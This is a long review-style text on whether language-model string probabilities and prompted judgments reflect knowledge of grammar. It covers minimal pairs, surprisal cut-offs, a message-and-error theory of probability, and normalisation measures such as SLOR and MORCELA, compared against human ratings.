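Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, argue that if probability reflected knowledge of grammar, a single surprisal cut-off should separate all the grammatical sentences from all the ungrammatical ones. To compare models and people on equal terms, they looked for the cut-off that best did this. It classified only 60% of sentences correctly for text-davinci-002 and 58% for text-davinci-003. They then repeated the analysis on probabilities that Hu and Frank had collected from 13 open models, and accuracy was between 55% and 61% on both the 80 sentences and BLiMP.

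| Test on the 80 sentences | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no question, free reply | 59.0% | 55.6% |
| Prompt that people saw (C or N) | Near chance | Near chance |
| String probability, one cut-off | 60% | 58% |
| String probability, minimal pairs | At or near 100%, except center embedding | At or near 100%, except center embedding |

The low accuracy of the cut-off is unsurprising. One of the grammatical sentences, about an ancient manuscript and a confused graduate student, has 26 words, while the ungrammatical "Gary still perhaps drives to work" has six. The long sentence will almost certainly have the higher surprisal, in which case no cut-off can classify both correctly. Dividing surprisal by the number of words made accuracy slightly worse, but it corrects only for length, not for rare words or unlikely events. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About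 Grammaticality?* (2025) gives the theoretical reply to this objection.

Leivada and colleagues anticipated the objection that pairs are needed to control for such influences. They reply that a model that needs a comparison already differs from people. However, it is researchers who need the comparison, to interpret the probabilities. GPT-4 judged single sentences well when asked. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier trained on models' internal activity was better than string probability at judging sentences, both with and without pairs.

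The table supports Leivada and colleagues on one point. On single sentences, the older models' probabilities and prompted answers were about equally poor, so much of the advantage of direct measurement here came from comparing the sentences in pairs. A fairer test of prompting would have compared P("Yes") for the two sentences of each pair, as Ide and colleagues did, but Hu and colleagues don't report this.

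In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) compared the probabilities that eight models gave to ordinary grammatical sentences with those they gave to sentences that were ungrammatical, rare, odd in meaning or odd in context. They concluded that differences in probability alone can't establish knowledge of syntax, which is a good reason to choose sentence pairs carefully.

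### Are the labels right?

Several of Dentella and colleagues' labels are open to dispute. They mark sentences as ungrammatical if "themselves" refers to one person, as when a foreman "saved themselves". Hu and colleagues point out that participants split into two groups on these sentences, one that followed the labels and one that accepted everything. Singular "themselves" is normal for some speakers, so this split probably reflects a real difference in usage rather than inattention. When a sentence's adverb order was labeled ungrammatical, participants still accepted it in 43% of judgments. Dentella and colleagues acknowledge that sticklers might reject one of the sentences they labeled grammatical because it uses "who" instead of "whom".

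Goldberg and colleagues, who include Hu and Mahowald, tested the labels on another set of sentences. They asked 120 people to rate seven examples that Dentella and colleagues had used in a different paper to show that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 misjudge grammar. They also asked GPT-4o to rate new sentences with the same structures, first with the same instructions as the people and then as a professional linguist would. The scale runs from 1 to 7, and higher is better.

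| Original sentence | Label | People | GPT-4o | GPT-4o as linguist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs dogs dog dogs | Good | 2.08 | 2 | 7 |
| Fish fishermen catch eat worms | Good | 2.19 | 3 | 7 |
| The key to the drawers are on the table | Bad | 4.71 | 2 | 2 |
| The village of the fundamentally flawed ideas have not met the criteria | Bad | 3.76 | 2 | 2 |
| More people have been to Russia than I have | Bad | 4.85 | 5 | 6 |
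| The patient the nurse the clinic had hired admitted met Jack | Good | 1.44 | 3 | 7 |
| The doctor the nurse the clinic had hired met Jack | Bad | 1.71 | 5 | 7 |

Goldberg and colleagues report that people contradicted six of the seven labels. But one of those six ratings, 3.76, is below the scale's midpoint of 4 and so agrees with the label "bad". That leaves five contradicted labels, still a majority.

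GPT-4o matched two labels with the ordinary instructions and five when asked to answer as a linguist. A wrong answer to "Is this grammatical?" can therefore mean that the model used an everyday standard where the researcher expected a technical one. But GPT-4o was wrong by either standard about the last test sentence, which is missing a verb and which people rated badly. It called its version grammatical and "just complex".

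### Were the tasks equal?

Leivada and colleagues doubt that pressing a key changes a person's judgment, and predict that people would do just as well typing their answers. This is probably right, but Hu and colleagues were mainly concerned that the models had no fixed format for their replies.

Leivada and colleagues also examined the models' raw replies to the new prompt and found some that didn't answer it, such as a remark about a lesson on the Civil War. Hu and colleagues had left this reply out. If such replies count as errors, people are more accurate than both older models. This doesn't affect the main new result, because Hu and colleagues had already reported that those two models were near chance. It also doesn't explain why GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 succeeded. Leivada and colleagues suggest that these models may have been trained on the 80 sentences, which were online by then, and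 people outside OpenAI can't easily rule this out.

Goldberg and colleagues also raised the question of how to compare people and models fairly on a test of reading comprehension. Each item is a description, for example of who kissed whom, followed by a question about whether a particular person was kissed. People answered 85.2% correctly when they could look back at the description and 73.0% when they couldn't. GPT-4 scored 81%, which is worse than people in the first condition and better than people in the second. Goldberg and colleagues consider the version without rereading more natural, but the version with rereading seems fairer because a language model can draw on the whole text when it computes its answer.

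Llama-2-70B assigned a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong one for every item. The newer model o1 answered every item correctly when asked.

Leivada and colleagues further argue that judging sentences is extremely easy for people, so it makes little sense to excuse models because the task is demanding. This may be true of adults, but *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) notes that children use language well before they can make explicit judgments about it. It adds that base models appear unable to make such judgments, but that the ability emerges after further training on small sets of instructions that contain no grammaticality judgments. So little unrelated training is unlikely to teach English grammar, so it more likely helps models use what they have already learned.

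### Larger models and reasoning models

In *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, the original group (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2024) tested whether larger models would close the gap. They asked Bard, ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the original question about four phenomena that had been difficult for earlier models. GPT-4 answered correctly 80.3% of the time, and people 76.1%.

GPT-4's advantage came entirely from grammatical sentences, where it scored 93.5%. Its overall score implies about 67% on ungrammatical sentences, which was above chance but below people's accuracy. It also changed its answer slightly more often than people did (in 12.5% of consecutive trials, compared with 9.6%). When Dentella and colleagues counted only the more frequent answer to each sentence, they found no significant difference in accuracy between GPT-4 and people.

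They conclude that GPT-4 is still not sensitive to grammaticality in the way people are. The evidence is modest. The difference in stability is small, and the ungrammatical sentences again include singular "themselves", so some of GPT-4's errors may be disagreements about usage. They also acknowledge that GPT-4 may have seen the sentences before.

*Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT* (Murphy, Leivada and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite bias in o3-mini-high, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. The model correctly rejected all 11 ungrammatical sentences in one test, but also rejected three of the five grammatical ones. One of these was "Jimmy expected himself to win Saul", which is grammatical if Saul is a prize, such as a pet. When asked in another test to sort sentences into four levels of acceptability, the model placed only one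 of ten partly acceptable sentences correctly.

Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that their samples are small and that they have no human scores. This lack of scores is a serious weakness, since three of the researchers had criticized Hu and colleagues for making claims about human-likeness without a suitable human comparison. The ratings that Goldberg and colleagues collected suggest that people share some of o3-mini-high's errors. For example, the model accepted "Fewer athletes have been to Beijing than I have", and people gave the similar sentence about Russia the highest rating of the seven. But the model also accepted a center-embedded sentence with a missing verb, a type to which people gave low ratings.

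Two other studies had more positive results. In *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models*, Johnsen (2025) asked models including GPT-4 and Llama 3 to rate sentences. Their ratings reliably separated grammatical from ungrammatical versions of two constructions that linguists use as evidence of sentence structure. In *Sparks of Pure Competence in LLMs*, Hardt (2025) found that GPT-4 remained accurate with three or four levels of center embedding, while people have great difficulty with more than one. GPT-4 therefore follows the rule better than people do, which makes it a worse model of human readers.

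A model's judgments about meaning can also be logically correct but differ from people's. Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared 25 models, including GPT-5, with 313 people in four languages. In one item, Mary said that Paul would get €50 if he mowed the lawn, but the lawn has not been mowed. People tend to infer that Paul did not get the money, although logically he might have. Some models followed the logic perfectly but did not make this everyday inference, while others applied a single interpretation to every sentence. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) cautions against treating agreement with people as evidence that a model reasons like a person.

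### Current models

The most recent comparison uses more people per sentence and newer models. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) took 348 BLiMP pairs, each already judged by about 20 people. They gave the pairs to Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna, either as a forced choice or as separate sentences to rate from 1 to 5. For 19 pairs, at most half of the people had chosen the sentence BLiMP labels as acceptable.

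The table shows how often each judge agreed with the majority of the other people, and how many of the unsupported labels it detected.

| Judge | Agreement with majority | Unsupported labels detected |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 86.9% | 47% |
| Five people, by majority | 93.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, forced choice | 95.3% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, forced choice | 94.0% | 20% |
| GPT-6 Luna, forced choice | 93.7% | 17% |
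| Gemini 3.8 Flash, ratings | 90.1% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, ratings | 82.7% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Luna, ratings | 81.2% | 38% |

With forced choice, all three models agreed with the majority more often than a panel of five people did. But when people rejected a BLiMP label, the models usually still agreed with it. For instance, people were evenly split between "James is pleasant to flee from" and "James is apt to flee from", but every model chose the first, which BLiMP labels as correct. The models may have learned the linguists' standard, or they may have been trained on BLiMP, which has been public since 2019. The detection rates are rough estimates because they depend on very few pairs.

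Tang and Qu also found a link between stated judgments and string probabilities. They used ten smaller open models to compute string probabilities for these pairs and for 1,693 pairs in Quebec French. Among the pairs whose labels people supported, the smaller models were 18.9 percentage points less accurate on the pairs that Gemini rated incorrectly than on the rest. The gap was smaller for pairs that a single person got wrong. A repeat of the study in Dutch found a gap of 13.4 points between the pairs that Gemini rated incorrectly and the rest.

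Large models' stated judgments tend to fail on the same sentence pairs as small models' string probabilities. This suggests that some errors come from what models learn from text rather than from how researchers question them. In one French pair, 92% of speakers preferred a sentence with "copinages" to the same sentence with the English loan "plugs". Only two of the ten smaller models gave the "copinages" sentence the higher probability, and the large models failed to prefer it in five of their six tests.

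## What string probability says about grammaticality

Direct measurement of string probability has to account for sentences that break the rules of English but are common, and for sentences that follow the rules but are so unusual that nobody has ever said them. Linguists were debating how probability relates to grammar decades before there were language models good enough to test.

### Probable errors and improbable correct sentences

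In 1957 Noam Chomsky compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse order, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Both are nonsense, but English speakers recognize only the first as grammatical. Chomsky assumed that neither string, nor any part of one, had ever occurred in English, and argued that any statistical model would therefore treat the two as equally remote from English (quoted in Futrell and Mahowald). He concluded that "grammatical" can't mean the same as "statistically probable".

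Chomsky was wrong about statistical models. *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success* (2025) points out that most language models assign a higher probability to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" than to the same words in reverse. Newer models have surely seen this famous sentence, but the result also holds for a less familiar one. *What can language models tell us about language?* (Futrell, 2026) reports that GPT-2 assigns "Flavorless sour thoughts dream angrily" a probability of about 2⁻⁹⁰ and the reversed string about 2⁻⁹³, which makes the grammatical order about eight times as probable.

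His conclusion still stands, however. Under GPT-2, the earlier ungrammatical example "Snails died the old" is roughly two trillion times as probable as the sentence about flavorless thoughts. Chomsky expected this too, writing that if we ranked strings of the same length by how closely they approximate English statistically, grammatical and ungrammatical ones would be "scattered throughout the list".

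Everyday mistakes show the difference between probability and grammaticality better than nonsense does. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" is ungrammatical, but people often make this kind of error when a plural noun comes just before the verb. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* contrasts it with a correct sentence that people would rarely use, about a cabinet key too rusty to go into its keyhole. GPT-2's probabilities for the two differ by a factor of 146 trillion. The paper states that the rusty-key sentence is the more probable one, but this must be a slip, because that sentence is twice as long and the example is meant to show that an ungrammatical sentence can be more probable than a grammatical one.

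Katzir (2026), in *Linguistics, LLMs, and the inference to the best explanation*, gives an example of each combination:

| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | Kim danced | The key to the cabinets were missing |
| Improbable | The lettuce the cabbage saw absconded | The a dog saw |

### Katzir's charge

In *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, Katzir (2023) argues that people can tell an unlikely sentence from an incorrect one, but that a language model can't, because any judgment it makes is based on likelihood. He calls the distinction "entirely foreign to ChatGPT and its fellow LLMs".

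To illustrate this, he gave GPT-4 the opening "The little duck that met the horses with the blue spots yesterday" and asked whether "are" or "destroys" was the better next word. The subject is a single duck, so only "destroys" is grammatical. GPT-4 chose "are" and explained that "destroys" would change the context abruptly and introduce a violent action.

This example is weak evidence. Katzir asked which word was better, not which was grammatical, and "destroys" is a strange thing to say about a duck. A choice between "is" and "are" would have tested agreement alone. The answer is also a prompted judgment, so it doesn't show which word GPT-4 assigned the higher probability as a continuation. Katzir accepts that later models may get this example right.

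His main argument doesn't depend on the example. He says in the 2026 lecture that language models "only output probabilities", and he thinks a grammar contains none, since linguists have yet to find a rule of syntax that depends on how probable something is. He allows that people may still learn their grammar statistically.

Even if a model's output is only a probability, grammar may have helped determine it. The probability that a person will say a particular sentence depends partly on the rules that person knows. Direct measurement works only if researchers can separate the effect of grammar from everything else that makes a sentence more or less probable.

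### Messages and errors

*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, by Jennifer Hu, Ethan Wilcox, Siyuan Song, Kyle Mahowald and Roger Levy, approaches this through a simple theory of how text comes about. A writer has a message *m* in mind and puts it into words. Either the result follows the rules of the language (*g* = 1) or the writer makes an error (*g* = 0). The probability of a string *s* is then the sum over all the ways in which it could have come about:

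P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

The sum covers every message and both values of *g*. P(m) is the probability that someone wants to express the message, P(g | m) is the probability that they do so correctly or incorrectly, and P(s | m, g) is the probability that *s* is the result.

The theory assumes that each message has exactly one correct form. A string is grammatical if it is the correct form of some message, and ungrammatical otherwise.

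Errors follow a simple pattern. Let ε be the probability of an error and K the number of different errors that a writer could make at that point, all equally likely. Any particular error then has a probability of about ε/K, and a second error multiplies the probability by ε/K again. If we ignore the small chance that the string came from some other message, we get

P(correct form) ≈ (1 − ε) × P(m)

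P(form with one particular error) ≈ (1 − ε) × (ε/K) × P(m)

Dividing the first by the second cancels P(m) and (1 − ε), leaving K/ε. So when two strings express the same message, the ratio of their probabilities depends only on the error. This is the formal argument for using minimal pairs. Marvin and Linzen had argued for them less formally, reasoning that a usable model has to tolerate errors and so can't assign ungrammatical sentences zero probability.

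The cancellation works only if the two strings really do share a message. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues call a pair meaning-matched if the grammatical string is the correct form of a message *m* and the ungrammatical string is very probably a failed attempt at the same message:

P(m | s′, g = 0) > 1 − δ, for some small δ

where s′ is the ungrammatical string. A minimal pair is a meaning-matched pair in which s′ contains only one error.

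To show what can go wrong, they combine "The" or "A" with "moon" or "moons" and "emerge" or "emerges". Three of the eight resulting strings are grammatical: "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". GPT-2 gives these three lower surprisal on average than the other five. But strings with "moon" also tend to have lower surprisal than strings with "moons", presumably because people mostly write about one moon. As a result, GPT-2 assigns the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge".

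The theory can explain this even if GPT-2 has learned subject-verb agreement. "The moon emerge" is one error away from "The moon emerges", so it gets about ε/K of the probability of a common message. If messages about one moon are more than K/ε times as common as messages about several, "The moon emerge" is still more probable than "The moons emerge".

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues count these two strings as a minimal pair because they differ by a single change. But the pair doesn't fit their own definition, since a reader of "The moon emerge" would guess that the writer meant one moon. That string should be paired with "The moon emerges". Their example "He went to the store herself" has the same problem if a researcher compares it with "Cordelia went to the store herself". The second sentence is grammatical, but people write "he" far more often than "Cordelia".

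### A numerical case

Some invented numbers show how large these effects can be. Suppose writers make an error 1% of the time (ε = 0.01) and ten different errors are possible (K = 10), so K/ε is 1,000. Suppose also that a common message has a probability of 10⁻⁹ and a rare one has a probability of 10⁻¹⁴.

| Message | Correct form | Form with one particular error |
|---|---|---|
| Common (10⁻⁹) | About 10⁻⁹ | About 10⁻¹² |
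| Rare (10⁻¹⁴) | About 10⁻¹⁴ | About 10⁻¹⁷ |

Within each row, the correct form is about 1,000 times as probable as the faulty one. A researcher who compares minimal pairs would rightly conclude that the rule has a strong effect. But the correct form of the rare message is about 100 times less probable than the faulty form of the common one. Any probability cut-off low enough to accept the rare correct sentence would also accept the common error.

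Researchers often use AUC to measure how well a score separates two groups. Here, AUC is the chance that a randomly drawn grammatical sentence has a higher probability than a randomly drawn ungrammatical one. An AUC of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. The table contains two sentences of each kind, giving four possible comparisons, and the grammatical sentence has the higher probability in three of them. The AUC is therefore 0.75, even though accuracy on minimal pairs is 100%.

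A model that made fewer errors would do better. If ε were 0.0001, the correct form in each pair would be 100,000 times as probable as the error, and the probability of the common error would fall to 10⁻¹⁴, the same as that of the rare correct sentence. But real sentences differ in probability by much more than these two messages, as the 146 trillion for the rusted key suggests, so even a very low error rate would leave a lot of overlap between correct and incorrect sentences.

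The example also helps explain how language models can nearly always write grammatical text even though their probabilities separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences so poorly, a puzzle that Hu, Wilcox and colleagues raise. A program that generates text picks strings in proportion to their probability. In the example, 99% of the total probability belongs to correct forms, so 99% of the generated sentences would be correct. The rare correct sentence is less probable than many of the errors, but the program would almost never produce that sentence or any one of those errors.

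### Three predictions and their tests

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues derived three predictions from the theory and tested them on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. They used two base models for each language, with GPT-2 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 for English.

**The two probabilities in a minimal pair should rise and fall together.** According to the theory, both sentences are more probable when the message they share is more common. If only grammaticality mattered, every ungrammatical sentence would have about the same tiny probability. The researchers found a strong correlation between the log probabilities of the two sentences, in both languages and with all the models.

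The theory also implies that the correlation is weaker when the two sentences differ more in meaning. To check this, the researchers used a separate model to turn each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then sorted the pairs into ten groups by the distance between their embeddings. The correlation generally fell as the distance grew.

These results rule out the idea that grammaticality alone determines probability, but they support the theory only modestly. The sentences in a minimal pair share nearly all their words, and shared words would produce a correlation under almost any account of string probability. Pairs that differ more in meaning also tend to share fewer words.

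**Differences in probability should match differences in people's ratings.** People rate a sentence lower if its message is implausible or if it contains an error. The two sentences in a minimal pair have the same message, so the error should account for the differences in both rating and log probability.

For this test, the researchers used 1,883 English sentence pairs from articles in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and 213 Chinese pairs from a syntax textbook. Speakers had already rated each sentence separately on a seven-point scale. Some pairs were badly matched, such as one that combined a grammatical sentence about apples falling onto a lower deck with "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence". The researchers therefore left out the quarter of pairs that differed most in wording.

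Among the rest, larger differences in log probability went with larger differences in ratings in both languages. In English this correlation weakened as the two sentences grew further apart in meaning, as the theory predicts, but in Chinese it did not clearly weaken. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues suggest that the English pairs covered a wider range of distances, that Chinese speakers' ratings may reflect somewhat different factors, or that the Chinese embeddings were less accurate. The sample size may be enough to explain the Chinese result, since ten groups made from 213 pairs contain at most about 21 pairs each, too few to show a gradual trend reliably.

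This prediction also requires a more complicated account of errors than the one above. If every error had the same probability, the difference in log probability would be the same for every minimal pair and could not correlate with the ratings. The observed correlation therefore suggests that some errors are less probable than others, and that people find the less probable ones worse.

String probability may separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when they are not compared in minimal pairs. The researchers pooled sentences from several English datasets and calculated the AUC for telling the two groups apart by probability. It never exceeded 0.75 for either model, even when they adjusted the scores for sentence length or word frequency. Within minimal pairs, the same models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability about 80% of the time.

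The gap between 0.75 and 80% looks small partly because 0.75 is the best result from several scoring methods. The gap is larger in Dutch in the baseline results of *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, which come from four base models scored by average log probability per token.

| Model | Dutch pairs correct | Dutch AUC | Chinese pairs correct | Chinese AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
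| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 75% | 0.58 | 59% | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 84% | 0.62 | 65% | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 82% | 0.61 | 61% | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 86% | 0.63 | 62% | 0.58 |

In Dutch, the models did well on pairs but only a little better than chance on the pooled sentences. In Chinese, they did poorly on both, so a lack of matching can't be the only problem there. On a set of unpaired Russian sentences, the AUC was between 0.44 and 0.47 for all four models, so an unacceptable sentence had a slightly better than even chance of scoring higher than an acceptable one. This is consistent with the theory if the unacceptable sentences in the set happen to express more common messages.

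### How much depends on the assumptions

The assumption that each message has only one correct form is false if "message" has its everyday meaning, because "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" are both correct and describe the same event. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues therefore treat a message as a meaning together with a choice of wording, so these two sentences count as different messages.

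This keeps the mathematics simple, but P(m) then covers both how often people want to express a meaning and how often they choose those words, that word order and that length. That makes it almost true by definition that a grammatical sentence is about as probable as its message. The theory's only substantial claim is that errors lower a sentence's probability by an amount that doesn't depend much on the message.

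That claim fails for some well-known constructions. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues mention sentences with three levels of center embedding, which people may well get wrong more often than other sentences. If writers left out a verb more often than they included it, a model that had learned English usage perfectly would assign a higher probability to the ungrammatical sentence than to the grammatical one.

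Agreement raises a similar but milder problem, since a plural noun before the verb makes one error much more common than the rest. Futrell reports that GPT-2 assigns "The keys to the cabinets are rusty" only about 3.25 times the probability of "The key to the cabinets are rusty", far below the 1,000 to 1 ratio in the numerical case. This is probably in part because the error is common. Another reason is that the faulty string has two possible sources, since the writer may have meant one key and chosen the wrong verb, or meant several keys and left off the "s".

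The theory also assumes that a grammatical sentence isn't similar in form to much more common ones. In the numerical example, suppose that one particular slip in expressing the common message produces the same string as the correct form of the rare message. Such slips would contribute about 10⁻¹² to the string's probability, while people who meant the rare message would contribute about 10⁻¹⁴. About 99% of the string's occurrences would be mistakes, so its probability would carry almost no information about the rare message.

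By this argument, a model that has learned the rules of grammar should assign a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a well-matched pair. But a model that does so hasn't necessarily learned the rules, since common word sequences can sometimes produce the same result. Researchers still have to choose pairs on which such shortcuts would fail.

### What is left of the threshold objection

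Leivada, Günther and Dentella argued that if string probability reflected knowledge of grammar, a single cut-off should separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. But no cut-off does so in the numerical case, even though its source of text follows the rules 99% of the time. The low accuracy they found with cut-offs is therefore no evidence that models lack grammatical knowledge.

Poor separation between the probabilities of grammatical and ungrammatical strings is not evidence for or against a model's knowledge of grammar. The theory predicts that separation may be poor, but not how poor, because that depends on how much the messages vary. A model that had learned no grammar would also separate the strings poorly. Only the results on matched pairs can distinguish such a model from one that has learned grammar.

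Leivada and colleagues have since made a different objection, which holds up better. In their experiment on possible and impossible language, they took 50 ordinary sentences and changed the end of each in four ways. For "John was craving a glass of cold water", the changes were:

- "cold beer", which is less frequent but normal
- "water cold", which is ungrammatical
- "cold tears", which is grammatical but odd in context
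- "cold laptops", which is grammatical but makes little sense

They reasoned that if probability were a reliable sign of grammaticality, the ungrammatical endings should stand out. All eight models assigned lower probabilities to the ungrammatical endings than to the merely infrequent ones. But in seven models, ungrammatical endings like "water cold" did not differ significantly in probability from endings like "cold tears", and in the eighth, the "cold tears" type was less probable. Endings like "cold laptops" were less probable than the ungrammatical ones in every model.

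This fits the theory of messages and errors. "Water cold" expresses an ordinary message with an error, while "cold laptops" correctly expresses a message that almost nobody would want to convey. If that message is rare enough, its rarity will lower the probability of "cold laptops" more than the error lowers the probability of "water cold".

But the experiment also shows that a drop in probability isn't enough to identify its cause. Leivada and colleagues compare this to judging how salty a dish is from the face of the person eating it, which works if two dishes differ only in salt but not if they may also differ in oregano. Minimal pairs work because a researcher has already made sure that the two sentences differ only in grammar. They can be used to test whether a model follows a rule that linguists already know, but string probability can't be used to determine whether a single unfamiliar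 sentence is ungrammatical or just strange. People can often make that distinction without a second sentence for comparison.

Katzir is right on this narrower point too. A string's probability is the sum of contributions from messages and errors, and nobody can tell from the sum how much came from each. But a model might keep them separate internally before it computes the probability. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* reports a signal in models' hidden states that tracks grammaticality and correlates only moderately with string probability. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) examines whether such a signal merely reflects probability, using low-probability grammatical sentences and high-probability ungrammatical ones.

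## Length, word frequency, wording and style

A minimal pair controls for how common a message is, because both sentences express the same message. Long sentences, rare words, competing wordings and odd formatting also affect string probability, and can hide what a model has learned. These influences are harder to remove, especially when researchers score sentences without a matched partner. Researchers have found remedies for most of them, but the remedies can overcorrect.

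### Correcting for length and frequency

Every extra word lowers a sentence's probability, and a rare word lowers it more than a common one. For example, "I saw a cat" and "I saw a yak" are about equally acceptable, but "yak" is much less probable than "cat" (Lau, Clark and Lappin, 2016, *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability*).

The simplest correction is the mean log probability, which divides by the number of words or tokens, *n*:

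mean log probability = log P(sentence) / n

This adjusts for length but not for rare words. SLOR, short for syntactic log-odds ratio, adjusts for both:

SLOR = (log P(sentence) − log Pᵤ(sentence)) / n

Pᵤ is the sentence's unigram probability, the product of its words' frequencies in a large sample of text. It ignores context and word order. SLOR therefore measures how much more predictable the words are in this sentence than their frequencies alone would make them. The numbers in this example are invented.

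| | "I saw a cat" | "I saw a yak" |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal of the sentence | 24 bits | 31 bits |
| Surprisal from word frequencies alone | 36 bits | 43 bits |
| Mean log probability | −24 / 4 = −6 | −31 / 4 = −7.75 |
| SLOR | (−24 + 36) / 4 = 3 | (−31 + 43) / 4 = 3 |

"Yak" adds 7 bits more than "cat" to both kinds of surprisal, so the difference disappears from SLOR but not from the mean.

Lau and colleagues tested these measures on sentences with many kinds of errors. They made the sentences by machine-translating ordinary text into another language and back. Crowd workers rated them from 1 to 4. The study also used 133 short example sentences written by linguists. The table gives the correlation between people's average ratings and the scores from a recurrent neural network, an older kind of language model. The last column shows how well one person's ratings match the average of the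 others.

| Sentences | Log probability | Mean log probability | SLOR | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British National Corpus | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| English Wikipedia | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| German Wikipedia | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Spanish Wikipedia | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Russian Wikipedia | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Linguists' examples | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.73 |

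SLOR did best on all the translated sentences but worse than plain log probability on the linguists' examples. Those examples have fewer than ten words each, so there was little variation in length to correct for. With only 133 sentences, the difference could also be due to chance.

SLOR doesn't suit every model. *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* (2019) reports that it performed poorly with the models tested there. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, notes that another measure worked better for BERT and XLNet, two models that use the words on both sides of a position:

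PenLP = log P(sentence) / ((5 + n) / 6)^0.8

PenLP corrects for length less strongly than dividing by the number of words would, and it doesn't correct for word frequency. A 20-word sentence is four times as long as a 5-word one, but PenLP divides its log probability by a number only about twice as large.

Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2025), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, let the data determine how much to correct. Their measure, MORCELA, adds two adjustable numbers to SLOR:

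MORCELA = (log P(sentence) − β log Pᵤ(sentence) + γ) / n

The score is the same as SLOR when β is 1 and γ is 0. Both numbers were estimated from people's ratings of 1,450 English sentences, separately for each model in the Pythia and OPT families. The resulting scores were checked on sentences left out of the estimation.

MORCELA correlated better with people's ratings than SLOR did for every model. For the two largest Pythia models, the correlation rose by up to 0.17, which closed 46% of the gap between SLOR's correlation and the correlation between two groups of people (0.86). The best β was always below 1 and the best γ always above 0, so SLOR overcorrected for both frequency and length.

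The yak example shows how SLOR can overcorrect for frequency. Suppose a better model assigns "yak" only 4 bits more surprisal than "cat" in this sentence. SLOR still compensates for the full 7 bits, so the yak sentence scores 3.75 and the cat sentence scores 3. A β of 4/7 would make the two scores equal. Tjuatja and colleagues found that larger models needed a lower β, and that a lower β was associated with better prediction of rare words from context.

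Most of the improvement came from γ, which raises the scores of short sentences relative to long ones. This probably helps because the first few words of any sentence have little context to make them predictable, and they make up a larger share of a short sentence.

SLOR fits large models worst, so it also understates their advantage over small ones. MORCELA avoids this but needs human ratings, which aren't available for every language or kind of sentence.

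Even corrected probabilities can match people's judgments less closely than a model's stated ratings do. Lappin describes an experiment by Jang and colleagues on sentences with translation errors. The stated ratings of the 8-billion-parameter InternVL3 correlated at 0.88 with people's ratings, compared with 0.72 for its normalized log probabilities. LLaVA 1.5 showed the opposite pattern, with 0.39 for its stated ratings and at least 0.72 for its probabilities. Lappin attributes the low correlation of LLaVA's ratings to a lack of training in following prompts. If he is right, LLaVA's ratings and InternVL3's probabilities both understate what the models have learned.

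### Minimal pairs with rare words

White and Arase's FreqBLiMP tests the effect of word frequency directly. They generated all 67 BLiMP paradigms three times, with 1,000 pairs each time, using common, rare and very rare nouns, verbs and adjectives. They kept the grammatical contrast in each paradigm and left names and words like "the" unchanged. These pairs test which verbs have a passive form:

| Words | Occurrences per million words | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
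|---|---|---|---|
| Common | About 3 to 300 | Andrea isn't avoided by Irene | Andrea isn't responded by Irene |
| Rare | 0.25 to 1.6 | All fitters are lauded by most laymen | All fitters are toiled by most laymen |
| Very rare | 0.016 to 0.16 | These enterprisers were lugged by the gasman | These enterprisers were lolled by the gasman |

Rare words made sentences far less probable. The average log probability per word fell by 2.58 from the most common words to the least common. If this is a natural logarithm, as is usual, each word became about 13 times less probable on average, and a six-word sentence about five million times less probable.

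Accuracy on the pairs hardly changed. The seven base models scored between 0.6 and 2.6 percentage points lower with very rare words than with common ones. Both sentences in a pair became less probable, but the acceptable one usually remained the more probable of the two.

The losses were concentrated in paradigms that depend on knowing a particular word. To reject "lolled by the gasman", a model must have learned that "loll", unlike "lug", can't take an object. Accuracy fell by an average of 14.1 points on this paradigm, and by 7.5 points where the model had to match "himself" or "herself" to the gender of a noun. Accuracy on agreement between a subject and verb separated by a relative clause improved by 9.1 points. White and Arase suggest that common words can form familiar but misleading combinations, and that using rare words avoids this.

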